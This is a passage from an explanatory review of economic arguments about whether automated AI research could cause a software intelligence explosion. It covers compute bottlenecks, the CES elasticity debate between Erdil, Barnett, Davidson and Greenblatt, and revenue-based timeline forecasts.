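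The answer also depends on how productive research is. Erdil and Barnett mention a higher estimate, that a 1% increase in research raises output by about 0.3%, which relies on Bloom and colleagues' assumption that research causes all productivity growth. At that rate, the same large group of AI workers would raise output by about 150% if they did research, nearly three times as much as in ordinary jobs. Erdil and Barnett consider the assumption unsupported, since productivity varies between countries and periods for many other reasons.

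Even a reliable estimate of research's share of growth would not show whether AI software could improve explosively. Almost all the research in the data was on things such as drugs, cars and crops, and none of it increased the number of researchers. A company's software could also improve a hundredfold before the effects were visible in national output. Erdil and Barnett accepted that AI research might be an exception, but separately doubted it because AI research needs experiments.

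Critics of the essay questioned the order in which AI would take over jobs. Erdil and Barnett expect AI to automate many routine jobs before research, because researchers need a wide range of abilities. But AI companies know their own research better than any other work, and they have records of it to train on. They also pay their researchers a great deal, so even an expensive AI replacement could be worth using. Few regulations require a human to do the work, and a failed idea in AI research does much less harm than a failed surgery. AI research could therefore be among the first jobs to be automated, even if it never accounts for most of AI's economic value.

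The critics also doubted that economic value was the right measure. A government that automated research into chips, weapons and AI might gain more power than one that automated its shops and offices, even if its economy grew less. They pointed out that the essay did not discuss automating chip research, which could form a feedback loop with software long before robots did most of the work in the economy.

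### Software, hardware and money together

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines these loops in one model. Its four authors, who are economists and AI researchers, include Korinek, who had earlier written with Trammell that automating research might not be enough by itself. In what they call the technological feedback loop, progress in one field makes research in other fields more productive, as when better chips let software researchers run more AI workers. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth in the model becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

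A small version of the Jones equation with only software and hardware shows why the combination matters. Suppose that AI does all software research and a share a of hardware research, and that spending on chips and human researchers stays constant. The AI workforce then grows with both software and hardware efficiency. If human and AI research combine with an elasticity of 1, progress accelerates when:

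*r*<sub>software</sub> + a × *r*<sub>hardware</sub> > 1

Hardware research has had high returns, which GATE puts at about 5.2, using an earlier estimate by Davidson based on the performance of graphics chips from 2006 to 2022. If AI did only 5% of hardware research, the second term would be 0.26, and software returns would need to be only 0.74 instead of 1. The chess estimate of 0.83, which was slightly too low for a software explosion, would then be high enough for a combined one. If AI did all hardware research, the condition would hold even if software returns were zero.

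Such a loop could still be slow to start. Better designs help only after the new chips are made and installed, and a chip factory typically takes around two years to build. Physical research may also be much harder to automate than programming. But someone can reject a software-only explosion and still expect a fairly similar one soon after AI begins to contribute to chip design.

Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and 5% of the work automated in other sectors, it reached a singularity within six years. The result challenges Erdil and Barnett's view that automation must spread widely through the economy before growth can accelerate dramatically. It doesn't contradict the Epoch AI researchers' doubts about how much better software can speed up progress on fixed chips, because the simulation lets progress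 in other sectors, and the money it brings in, feed back into research.

The main objection is that tasks are complements, so automating 5% of them achieves little while people still have to do the other 95%. Davidson and colleagues found that such bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. In the GATE example, where displaced workers leave the workforce, output could rise at most tenfold when AI did 90% of tasks, but a hundredfold at 99%. A bottleneck that would stop growth if automation stayed at a fixed level may therefore never stop it if AI keeps taking over the remaining tasks. The disagreement is then largely about how quickly AI can move from software to everything else.

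Like the Jones equation they build on, these models also set no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises the same concern about standard growth models. No one has yet measured the combined loop well. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) leaves to future work the task of estimating the condition for self-sustaining acceleration with economic feedback, and suggests surveys and field experiments inside AI companies to improve the estimates.

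## The argument from a fixed stock of compute (March to April 2025)

In their March 2025 Epoch AI essay on broad automation, Erdil and Barnett also argued briefly against a software explosion. The estimates from 2024 had suggested that an explosion was about as likely as not if software research needed only researchers' effort. Erdil and Barnett thought that assumption was probably wrong. They argued that AI research needs both thinking and data from experiments, and that neither can fully replace the other.

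If a company automated its research but got no new chips, the extra labour would help a great deal at first, because AI researchers could rewrite slow code, check results and discard weak ideas before testing them. But the company would soon have far more promising ideas than it could test. Improvements would also keep getting harder to find, so progress would slow until more chips arrived. AI could speed up the supply of chips too, but Erdil and Barnett thought this would require using AI throughout the chip industry, and probably in the industries that supply it.

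### Evidence that experiments matter

Some of Erdil and Barnett's evidence comes from growth rates. Among the kinds of software for which they had data, AI had the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. This is what one would expect if experiments drive progress, but the number of researchers was growing almost as fast. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites estimates that staff at the leading labs grew two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2025, while the total stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year. When labour, compute and efficiency all rise together, one can't tell from their growth rates which input mattered more. Erdil and Barnett accepted that the match is weak evidence of how well one input could replace the other.

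Erdil and Barnett also pointed out that software libraries, coding assistants and laboratory instruments have taken over much of the work researchers once did by hand, yet science has not accelerated dramatically. This suggests that research tasks are complements, so the tasks not yet automated limit overall progress. As they acknowledged, this evidence doesn't directly show whether thinking can replace experiments. It is also weak evidence about full automation, because in all these cases people still did the remaining tasks.

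No good estimate of the elasticity of substitution existed for AI research, so Erdil and Barnett looked at other parts of the economy. The evidence that attracted most attention came from *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (2014), in which Oberfield and Raval estimated how easily labour and capital replace each other in US manufacturing. They used data on individual plants, counting changes within plants as well as shifts of production between plants that rely more on machines and plants that rely more on workers. They found that the elasticity was about 0.7 and had been stable since 1970.

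The published version of the study, *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2021), puts the elasticity between 0.5 and 0.7, with a slight decline since 1970. The 2014 version also reports a substantially higher elasticity in less developed countries, so it varies even within manufacturing.

Erdil and Barnett wrote that an elasticity of 0.7 would make a software explosion end before efficiency had improved tenfold. They did not show the calculation.

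### The ceiling in the CES function

Davidson tried to reconstruct it in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note from April that replies to the essay. Davidson used the CES function, whose name stands for "constant elasticity of substitution". Applied to AI research, it is:

R = [αK<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − α)L<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>

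K is the compute available for experiments and L is research labour, both measured relative to today's amounts, so both start at 1. R is the combined research input, which also starts at 1, and Davidson treats it as the pace of software progress. The weight α sets the importance of compute. The exponent ρ equals 1 − 1/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution, so ρ is negative when the inputs are complements.

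Suppose that labour grows without limit while compute stays at 1. Because ρ is negative, L<sup>ρ</sup> shrinks towards zero. Only the compute term remains, and R approaches α<sup>1/ρ</sup>. With equal weights, α is one half and the ceiling is:

R<sub>max</sub> = 2<sup>−1/ρ</sup> = 2<sup>σ/(1 − σ)</sup>

At the manufacturing elasticity of 0.7, the ceiling is 2<sup>7/3</sup>, or about 5, so an unlimited number of AI researchers would make software improve at most about five times as fast as today. Davidson rounds the corresponding ρ to −0.4, which raises the ceiling to about 6. At ρ = −0.2, it is about 30. With the range of elasticities that Oberfield and Raval published in 2021, it would be between 2 and 5.

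The table shows how R approaches the ceiling with equal weights:

| Research labour (today = 1) | σ = 0.7 | ρ = −0.2 (σ = 0.83) | ρ = 0 (σ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 3.7 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 4.5 | 10 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.0 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 5.0 | 32 | No ceiling |

The elasticity makes little difference with ten times the labour, but with a thousand times as much, research runs 4.5 times as fast under one elasticity and 32 times as fast under another. Most of the formula's implications for an explosion therefore depend on a part of the curve that nobody has observed.

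The weights also matter, though the debate paid less attention to them. At today's amounts, α is the percentage by which the pace rises when compute rises by 1%. If a company divides its budget efficiently, α is also compute's share of research spending. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. If compute accounted for the rest, α would be two thirds, and the ceiling would fall from 5 to about 2.6 at an elasticity of 0.7, and from 32 to less than 8 at ρ = −0.2. If compute accounted for only a third, the ceilings would be about 13 and 243.

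### From a limit on pace to a limit on the total gain

A ceiling on the pace of progress doesn't by itself limit how far software can improve. At five times the normal pace, software could still become a million times as efficient if that pace lasted long enough. But under the Jones equation the pace would not last, because improvements get harder to find.

If λ and β are both 1, the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to research input divided by efficiency. If huge numbers of AI researchers then raise research input to five times its old level and keep it there, progress is five times as fast at first. It slows to 2.5 times its old pace when efficiency has doubled, and returns to its old pace when efficiency has risen fivefold. That fivefold gain in efficiency is less than one order of magnitude, as Erdil and Barnett said.

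If software had previously been tripling in efficiency every year, the explosion would produce the fivefold gain in about nine months instead of 18. Efficiency would then rise more slowly than before automation. After about two and a half years, the company would be no further ahead than if it had kept its old pace, which it could have done only by adding researchers and chips.

The result depends on the returns to research, *r*. Progress is back to its old pace when efficiency has risen by a factor of 5<sup>*r*</sup>. That factor is 3.8 with the chess estimate of *r* (0.83), about 10 with the median for computer vision (1.44), and about 300 with the median for SAT solvers (3.54). The claim that an explosion would fizzle within one order of magnitude therefore depends on *r* being below about 1.4, as well as on an elasticity of 0.7. Most of the 2024 estimates of *r* were near or below 1.4,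 but they were too uncertain to rule out higher returns.

Davidson reached the claim differently, reasoning that progress at no more than six times today's speed is too slow for an explosion, even before ideas get harder to find. This argument is about a limit on speed, whereas Erdil and Barnett wrote about the improvement in efficiency.

Removing the ceiling would not be enough to produce an explosion. With an elasticity of exactly 1 and equal weights on labour and compute, doubling research labour on fixed compute raises research input by only 41%. For progress to accelerate, the returns to research input would then have to exceed 2 rather than 1. Whether experiments need less compute as software improves can therefore matter as much as the elasticity.

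### Davidson's reply

Davidson called compute bottlenecks one of the strongest objections to a software explosion, but did not think factories were a good guide to how severe the bottlenecks would be. The elasticity is hard to estimate even for factories. Estimates typically come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, while an explosion would change that ratio by several orders of magnitude. Economists use the CES function largely because it is mathematically convenient, and nobody has tested it over such a range. These are good reasons to distrust the ceiling of 5, but they apply equally to any other ceiling from the same formula, including Davidson's own.

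Estimates over longer periods also tend to show that labour and capital replace each other more easily. Jones suggests that a factory that suddenly gets many more workers can't use them well with its existing machines, but over the years people invent methods that suit the new mix, so the elasticity approaches 1 in the long run. Davidson argues that an AI company might go through the same adjustment in days or weeks, because its researchers would think so fast. The adjustment could take longer if researchers have to run experiments to find methods that need fewer of them.

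In principle, thinking can replace computing altogether. Davidson gives a toy example, which he credits to the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which an unlimited number of AI researchers work out in their heads what a neural network would do. No company could do this, since the AI researchers would themselves run on chips. The example shows only that the ceiling can't be exact when labour is unlimited.

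Another difference is that the manufacturing estimates describe the effect of adding workers, whereas AI researchers would also become smarter and faster. Davidson cites a survey by Kokotajlo and the forecaster Eli Lifland, who asked eight AI researchers to compare a company whose researchers were all as good as its median employee with one whose researchers were all as good as its best. The median guess was that the second company would progress six times as fast. If so, differences in ability among existing people matter about as much as unlimited labour does at the manufacturing elasticity. But eight guesses are weak evidence, and no real company consists entirely of median employees. Greater ability also raises the ceiling only if it lets researchers learn more from each experiment. If a brilliant researcher only does the work of a thousand ordinary ones, that is just more labour in the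 formula, and the ceiling does not change.

Davidson gives more weight to the argument, also made by Patel, that more efficient software lets a lab run more experiments on the same chips, at least with models of a given capability. Labour and experiments then grow together, so neither runs short. In the CES function, doubling both inputs doubles research input whatever the elasticity, and there is no ceiling. If Davidson is right, the elasticity from manufacturing matters very little, and an explosion would again depend on whether the returns to research are above 1.

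The note also argues that the ceilings are too low to be believable. Davidson had heard that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies maximum speeds between about 2 and 100 times today's. He finds a maximum below 10 implausible and is doubtful of one below 30. With unlimited expert labour, a lab could:

- run smaller experiments and stop the unpromising ones early
- design each experiment to be more informative
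- optimise every part of its software
- come up with much better ideas for algorithms

A washing-machine manufacturer has few comparable opportunities. It can't learn how to build a better machine by building one a thousandth of the size.

This argument influences Davidson's preferred range for ρ (−0.2 to 0) more than any other, but it rests on judgement and conversations with AI researchers. Someone who expects labour to have little effect without more chips would reject its premise. Davidson acknowledges that a sceptic could accept and defend a low maximum speed, and thinks this approach deserves more work.

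Finally, some ways of improving AI may need few large experiments. Researchers might build better tools around existing models, use those models to produce training data, or extrapolate from tiny tests. The CES function describes a process in which a shortage of one input holds back everything. Davidson suggests that AI companies would instead choose whichever method made the best use of plentiful labour, so compute would have to limit every method before it could stop an explosion. Some of these methods may bring only limited progress, in which case a company using them would eventually need large experiments again.

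Davidson concluded that compute probably wouldn't prevent an explosion in its early stages but could well stop it after a few orders of magnitude of progress. According to the note, values of ρ between −0.2 and 0 make little difference while research labour is ten to a thousand times the human contribution. At a thousand times, however, the formula gives a pace of 10 if ρ is −0.2 and 32 if ρ is 0, a large difference when forecasting how many months an explosion would take.

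The disagreement with Erdil and Barnett was smaller than the length of the reply suggests. They had called a software explosion unlikely by default, but acknowledged that AI research might be an unusual field with an elasticity of 1 or more. Davidson, who put the chance of an explosion at 10 to 40%, was unsure whether the two sides disagreed about the conclusion.

### What has happened since 2012

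Greenblatt thought Davidson had conceded too much by using the formula at all. In the comments on the forum version of the note, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Greenblatt argued that the history of AI contradicts a low elasticity. Compute for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in the 13 years since AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that started the boom in deep learning. The number of people working on frontier AI had grown by only three or perhaps four orders of magnitude. If the two were strong complements, one of them should have become a hard limit during that time.

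The CES function shows how severe the limit would have been with an elasticity of 0.7 and compute growing ten thousand times more than labour since 2012. If labour and compute were equally important in 2012, doubling compute today would make research only about 1% faster, and companies would have little reason to buy more. If the two are equally important today instead, doubling the number of researchers in 2012 would have made research only about 1% faster. Neither result fits what companies have done, since they have competed for both chips and researchers.

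Greenblatt added that a low elasticity does not fit how AI companies divide their budgets. If compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to researchers and the elasticity is 0.7, a lab should buy about five times as much compute per researcher. Its spending on compute would then fall by half relative to its spending on salaries. Greenblatt thought AI companies had clearly not been spending a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as chips got cheaper.

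Another commenter objected that the ratio of compute to labour can't be interpreted without prices. Compute has become much cheaper and researchers' pay has risen, so companies would have bought more compute per researcher even if the elasticity were low. The objection is correct, but the change in prices seems too small to be consistent with an elasticity of 0.7. At that value, relative prices would have had to change by a factor of about 500,000 to explain a ten-thousandfold rise in the ratio. If the price of a given amount of computing halves every two years, it falls only about 90-fold in 13 years, and researchers' pay rose by far less than the remaining factor of several thousand.

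In the other argument, Greenblatt imagines an AI company with OpenAI's chips and a staff of aliens who think ten times more slowly than people, the best of them only as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. Greenblatt guesses this company would make progress perhaps ten times more slowly than OpenAI. In that case, a company whose staff all thought ten times faster than people and matched OpenAI's best researchers should make progress perhaps ten times faster than OpenAI, or more. It would be a strange coincidence if the benefits of better researchers ended at exactly the level human researchers have reached.

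### Near-frontier experiments

Davidson found the historical argument fairly compelling against the simple formula and moved further towards values of ρ above −0.2. But he suggested that a different formula could survive it. The scarce input might be near-frontier experiments, which are large enough to show what will work in the biggest training runs. If such an experiment takes 1% of the compute of a frontier training run, the number a lab can run is:

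E = 100 × (the lab's total compute ÷ the compute of its frontier run)

A lab with ten times the compute of its frontier run could do 1,000 of these experiments. If it then got ten times as many chips and made its frontier run ten times larger, it could still do only 1,000. Total compute has risen enormously since 2012, but the number of near-frontier experiments has not, and Davidson guesses that this number has fallen slightly. Davidson also guesses that research labour has grown only about tenfold after allowing for duplicated work and less able recruits. With ρ = −0.4 and equal weights at the start, a 1% increase in labour would now raise research input by about 0.3%, down from 0.5%. Experiments would be scarcer than before, but adding researchers would still help. Davidson thinks this is roughly realistic. This account would also explain why labs keep spending more on compute, since they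 need more just to keep the number of large experiments constant.

This version also weakens the argument that experiments get cheaper. Suppose a lab doubles the efficiency of its software and uses the gain to train a better model with the same number of operations. An experiment at 1% of that scale uses as much compute as before, so compute again limits the lab to the same number of experiments. The dispute is then about how small a useful experiment can be. Paino's warning about innovations that fail at large scale supports the sceptics.

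Davidson's original note had argued against this version. Training runs had grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run far fewer near-frontier experiments than ten years earlier, yet software progress hadn't slowed. A commenter replied that the number of experiments needn't have fallen at any single company. A lab that spends 100 times as much on each model can still devote half of its training compute to 500 experiments at a thousandth of full scale. Davidson thought labs had increased their largest runs faster than their total compute, but was not confident.

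More researchers could also have made up for fewer experiments. With ρ = −0.4, ten times the labour and half as many experiments would still raise research input by almost 50%. But GATE's developers estimated that software has improved ten-thousandfold since 2014, which is about 13 doublings. If research input rose by only half in that time, the returns to research would have to be above 20, and ideas would hardly have become harder to find. Near-frontier experiments would then limit the pace of an explosion, but it could continue at that pace until software approached its physical limits. This is a problem for sceptics who argue that progress would fizzle out within one order of magnitude, because their argument requires much lower returns.

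The slow aliens are also a problem for the near-frontier version, which implies that they would have no use for more compute because they couldn't write code fast enough to use what they had. Human researchers constantly ask for more chips, so their companies are not in that position. Davidson says this evidence could justify believing in what looks like a coincidence. But he still thinks the aliens would benefit from more compute, which they could use to search automatically through many designs, and he regards their case as probably the best argument against this version.

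Davidson also considered a limit much like Ord's minimum length for a round of improvement. If experiments must run one after another, neither more researchers nor experiments that use less compute can shorten the sequence beyond a certain point. Davidson expects this limit to have some effect but doubts that it would keep progress below ten times today's pace. He argues that no other science has grown so large that adding researchers was pointless.

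Estimates of the elasticity depend on whether compute or near-frontier experiments is treated as the input. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated it at about 2.6 for compute and close to zero for near-frontier experiments. Newer models of automated research don't necessarily help. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) treats research tasks as complements with an elasticity of 0.61, but explicitly leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments.

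*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests several field experiments, including one that would measure the elasticity directly by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute. This would be expensive, though a company could reduce the cost by varying AI labour instead of human labour. A much cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, with twice as much compute, and with both.

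## Ege Erdil's forecast and the room for efficiency gains (April 2025)

In the same month as Davidson's reply, Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, put the chance of a software explosion within ten years at about 10%. He counted as an explosion any period of at least a few consecutive months in which AI algorithms improve ten times as fast as before while the stock of compute grows no more than twofold.

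The event requires a high pace of progress but not a high total gain. Three months at ten times the normal pace would produce two and a half years of ordinary progress, which is about a 16-fold gain if software efficiency normally triples every year. The manufacturing elasticity of 0.7 would cap the pace at about five times today's and rule the event out, so giving it even a 10% chance requires some doubt about that elasticity.

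The limit on compute is also loose. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the world's stock of AI chips, measured by computing power, tripled in 2025. At that rate it doubles in about seven and a half months, so a burst of progress lasting three or four months would count even if the stock kept growing at that pace.

### Three reasons for doubt

Erdil thinks people underestimate how hard it is to automate a researcher's job because they think only of writing code and interpreting results, and overlook the messy details of real workplaces. He therefore doesn't expect AI research to be much easier to automate than remote work in general.

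He also repeated the March essay's argument that a shortage of experiments and data would probably make an explosion fizzle out.

His remaining reason is that researchers understand "software efficiency" poorly, although he had worked on several projects to measure it. In the usual models, better software reduces the compute needed equally at every level of capability. But most of the important innovations seem to help only when a developer uses a lot of compute. If so, software progress would slow once compute stopped growing.

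Erdil called these arguments "not very strong" and thought an explosion about as likely as not if they fail. If an explosion can happen only when all three fail, his 10% forecast implies a 20% chance that they do. If the arguments were independent, each would need only a 42% chance of being right to produce that figure. Each needs a somewhat higher chance because two of them overlap, as both concern a shortage of compute.

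The 10% also depends on how soon Erdil expects capable AI. He gave about a 30% chance that AI would be able to do all remote work within ten years. A software explosion would probably lead to such AI quickly, so most of the 10% should fall within the 30%. In that case, if AI can do all remote work by 2035, the chance that a software explosion happened along the way is up to a third.

### How much computing an AI worker needs

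People who forecast an explosion usually assume that AI researchers would become cheap, fast and numerous soon after they became possible. Erdil doubts this because AI's advantage over people shrinks as its tasks become more like ordinary work. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, he wrote, but only about a thousand times faster at translation. They are less than ten times faster at the kind of work done by Deep Research, an OpenAI agent that searches the web and writes reports. Newer models also produce long chains of reasoning before each answer or action, which makes them more expensive to run.

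Erdil favours an explanation based on Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines struggle with things people find easy. Brains evolved to be efficient at seeing, moving and acting, but were under no pressure to become efficient at multiplication. In the podcast with Barnett, he illustrated this with chess. Computers needed about 100,000 times more computing power, counting software improvements as extra computing power, to go from club player to world champion level. Human brains vary very little in size or energy use, so such a large gap between players suggests that evolution never optimised brains for chess. Where nearly everyone is about equally competent, as with assembling furniture, brains are probably already efficient and machines have less room to beat them.

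Erdil concluded that AI would at first need at least as much compute to do all remote work as the brains of the people who do it now. For a rough date, he compared the world's AI chips with all human brains. If prices keep falling at the recent rate, a dollar will buy about 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations in 20 years:

3 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations per dollar × $10<sup>13</sup> a year ÷ 3.2 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds a year ≈ 10<sup>26</sup> operations per second

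Eight billion human brains, at 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second each, have a combined capacity of 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations per second. The chips would therefore have about 12 times that capacity, which Erdil rounds to ten. At the same prices, spending $1 trillion a year instead of $10 trillion would still buy slightly more than one brain's worth of computing for every person alive. The world's spending on AI infrastructure in 2026 is close to $1 trillion.

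The result depends much more on the figure for the brain, which is a rough estimate. The chips would supply only about an eighth of humanity's brainpower if a brain does the equivalent of 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, but more than a thousand times humanity's brainpower if it does 10<sup>13</sup>. If spending stayed constant and AI chips kept becoming about 30% more cost-effective each year, as they have been, a tenfold error in the brain figure would move the date by about nine years. If the stock of compute kept tripling every year, the same error would move the date by only about two years.

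On that faster trend, AI chips would match all human brains in computing power around 2031. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s. Each H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, which is Erdil's figure for one human brain. But to stay on that trend, spending would have to pass $10 trillion a year by about 2031, and Epoch AI doubts that compute can keep growing this fast unless AI transforms the economy.

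The computing power of all human brains may also be too high a bar, since most people don't do remote work and remote workers work only about a quarter of the hours in a week. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) cites an estimate of 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. If they work 40 hours a week, their brains do as much computing on the job as 24 million H100s running nonstop, only slightly more than the world had bought by the end of 2025. Many of those chips were training models or choosing advertisements, but a shortage of raw computing power still can't fully explain why AI had not taken over most of this work.

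In the podcast, Erdil made a similar point about training. He estimated that a brain does about 10<sup>24</sup> operations while learning. A few years earlier, one could have blamed AI's failings on models being trained with less computation than that. By 2025 the largest models had used about 50 times as much, according to the figure in GATE, and still lacked the common sense of an ordinary person. Erdil took this as a reason for caution, because AI software is evidently much less efficient than the brain and nobody knows how fast the gap is closing. But if his estimate for the brain is right, the gap also shows that software has plenty of room to improve, since human-level ability is possible with a fiftieth of the compute used to train the largest models. It doesn't show how quickly researchers could get there on a fixed number of chips.

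Li and Bye's estimates allow a rough test of Erdil's view of AI workers. They calculated that the hardware produced from 2025 to 2027 could run about 33 to 167 million agents on the best models. Because agents can run around the clock, they would match the working hours of 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model.

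Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues, the three years would add the equivalent of about 130 million H100s. Each top agent would then use between 0.8 and 4 H100s, which is about the computing power of a human brain or somewhat more, and each cheap agent would use about a fifteenth of an H100. Erdil's expectation therefore looks about right for the best models but much too high for the cheaper ones. The comparison is loose, since an agent can't do everything a worker can but is often much faster at what it can do.

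Epoch AI's research, summarised by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, also shows that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. But Erdil's argument is mainly about the period just after AI learns to do a job. If the first AI researchers were expensive but became ten times cheaper within a year, their initial cost would only delay an explosion.

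### Revenue per chip

Erdil supported his view of AI workers with an estimate of the AI industry's revenue per chip. In early 2025, AI companies were earning perhaps a few tens of billions of dollars a year, and the world had a few million H100 equivalents. That works out to about $10,000 a year per H100 equivalent, close to the world's economic output per person. The figure had not risen since ChatGPT appeared in 2022, although models had become far more capable. Erdil did not expect it to rise dramatically until AI had automated the whole economy, and he would not have been surprised if it fell.

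The figure held until the end of 2025 at the two leading companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was then using 1.74 million H100 equivalents and Anthropic 1.19 million. Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, put the companies' combined annualised revenue at $30 billion, which again comes to about $10,000 per H100 equivalent.

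Revenue then grew faster than compute. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026), and OpenAI's was $50 billion that month (Mills, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, 2026). Their compute has to be extrapolated. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold (Josh You, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*), so the table assumes that their chips multiplied at a rate between the two. It also assumes that the world's stock of chips kept tripling.

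| | End of 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue, OpenAI and Anthropic | $30 billion | $131 billion |
| H100 equivalents they use | 2.9 million | 7 to 9 million |
| Revenue per H100 equivalent they use | $10,000 | $14,000 to $18,000 |
| Their revenue per H100 equivalent running worldwide | $1,900 | $3,300 |

The last row is closer to what Erdil calculated, but it leaves out the revenue of every other AI company. His $10,000 figure was probably too high for the whole world, because Epoch AI's later estimates imply more chips existed in early 2025 than he assumed. The October total also mixes two accounting methods, since Anthropic counts sales through partners in full and OpenAI does not.

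On these estimates, revenue per chip at the two companies rose by 40% to 80% in ten months. Some of the increase reflects scarcity. Rental prices for AI chips had risen by about 30% by May 2026, and Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. An H100 equivalent can also do more work than before. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Revenue per unit of agent work may therefore hardly have risen.

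This fits Erdil's prediction, but the measure is a poor guide to how productive AI workers are. Competition pushes the price of AI work towards the cost of the chips that do it. A chip that rents for $2 an hour costs about $17,500 a year, and AI companies might earn roughly that from it even if their customers got ten times as much value. A company using its own AI to do research would receive all of that value, but none of it would appear as revenue.

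### Extrapolating to $20 trillion

Erdil expects fast progress only after AI has largely automated the economy, so his view of an explosion depends on when that happens. He found no benchmark that measures how close AI is to automating remote work, so he used revenue. Wages make up about 60% of US output, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of wages, or about $7.4 trillion a year. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, which suggests $30 trillion in such wages worldwide. Erdil lowered this to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer of these jobs.

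He then asked when Nvidia's revenue would reach that level. Nvidia publishes its results every quarter and sells to almost everyone who builds AI. Customers spent about $100 billion on its AI chips in 2024. Reaching $20 trillion would take between seven and eight more doublings, or 7 to 8 years at roughly one doubling a year.

Erdil thought such growth would almost certainly slow. The revenue of the world's internet companies doubled every year in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion, but has doubled fewer than four times since, even before adjusting for inflation. Nvidia's growth was already slowing in percentage terms. Its annualised revenue had risen by $20 billion each quarter since early 2023, and at that rate revenue would take about 250 years to reach the threshold. Erdil considered that pace far too pessimistic and chose a path in between, with the growth rate falling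 by about 30% with every doubling.

That slowdown turns 8 years into about 20. Each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before, so if the first takes nine months, the seventh takes more than six years. The exact rate of slowdown is a guess. Erdil argued that any reasonable allowance for a slowdown would push the date decades away, but a mild one would add only a few years.

Erdil also gave different dates on different occasions. In the interview with Patel, he gave 2045 for AI that can do literally everything a remote worker can, and Besiroglu gave a date about five years earlier. In the podcast with Barnett, Erdil said about 30 years for AI that can do any job that someone could in principle do remotely, down from 40 in late 2023.

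The slowdown has not happened so far. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, 103% more than a year earlier. Its annualised revenue rose by almost $60 billion a quarter over that year, three times the steady increase that Erdil had observed. If annualised revenue keeps doubling every year, it will reach $20 trillion in early 2032, at the early end of his original extrapolation. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports that the company forecasts revenue of about $130 billion for the next quarter, which would be an increase of 12%, after 20% in the latest quarter.

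A year and a half of fast growth doesn't refute a forecast about the following two decades. If the slowdown began now, with each doubling taking 1.4 times as long as the last, Nvidia would still need about 20 years to reach the threshold. By then it would be selling chips worth almost a fifth of the world's current economic output, which is hard to imagine unless growth has sped up a great deal.

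AI companies' revenue has grown even faster. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and had reached $105 billion by August 2026. In late 2023, Erdil had expected the leading labs to take about ten years to reach $30 billion to $100 billion a year. He admitted in the podcast that he had been too pessimistic, and called this probably his most informative mistake of the past year. Besiroglu told Patel that $100 billion in revenue for OpenAI would not change his mind much, but $500 billion would.

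There are some signs of a slowdown here too. Anthropic's revenue grew by 141% in the second quarter of 2026 and by 45% in the third, and Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic's growth just flattened (really)*, inferred that revenue had barely grown between July and September. Growth then seems to have resumed, since the figure for the end of October was 25% above the $65 billion that Anthropic had reportedly reached by the end of July. That is still a pace of about 2.4-fold a year.

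The forecast date depends as much on the choice of revenue threshold as on the trend. For Nvidia to earn $20 trillion from remote work, AI companies would have to collect all the wages employers now pay for it and spend everything on chips. If they kept a tenth of the value of the work, automating all of it would bring them about $2 trillion a year. If revenue tripled each year, OpenAI and Anthropic would reach that in the spring of 2029. Extrapolating revenue can therefore support dates from 2029 to the 2040s, depending on whose revenue one counts, how much of the value AI companies keep and when growth slows.

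### Barnett's shorter timeline

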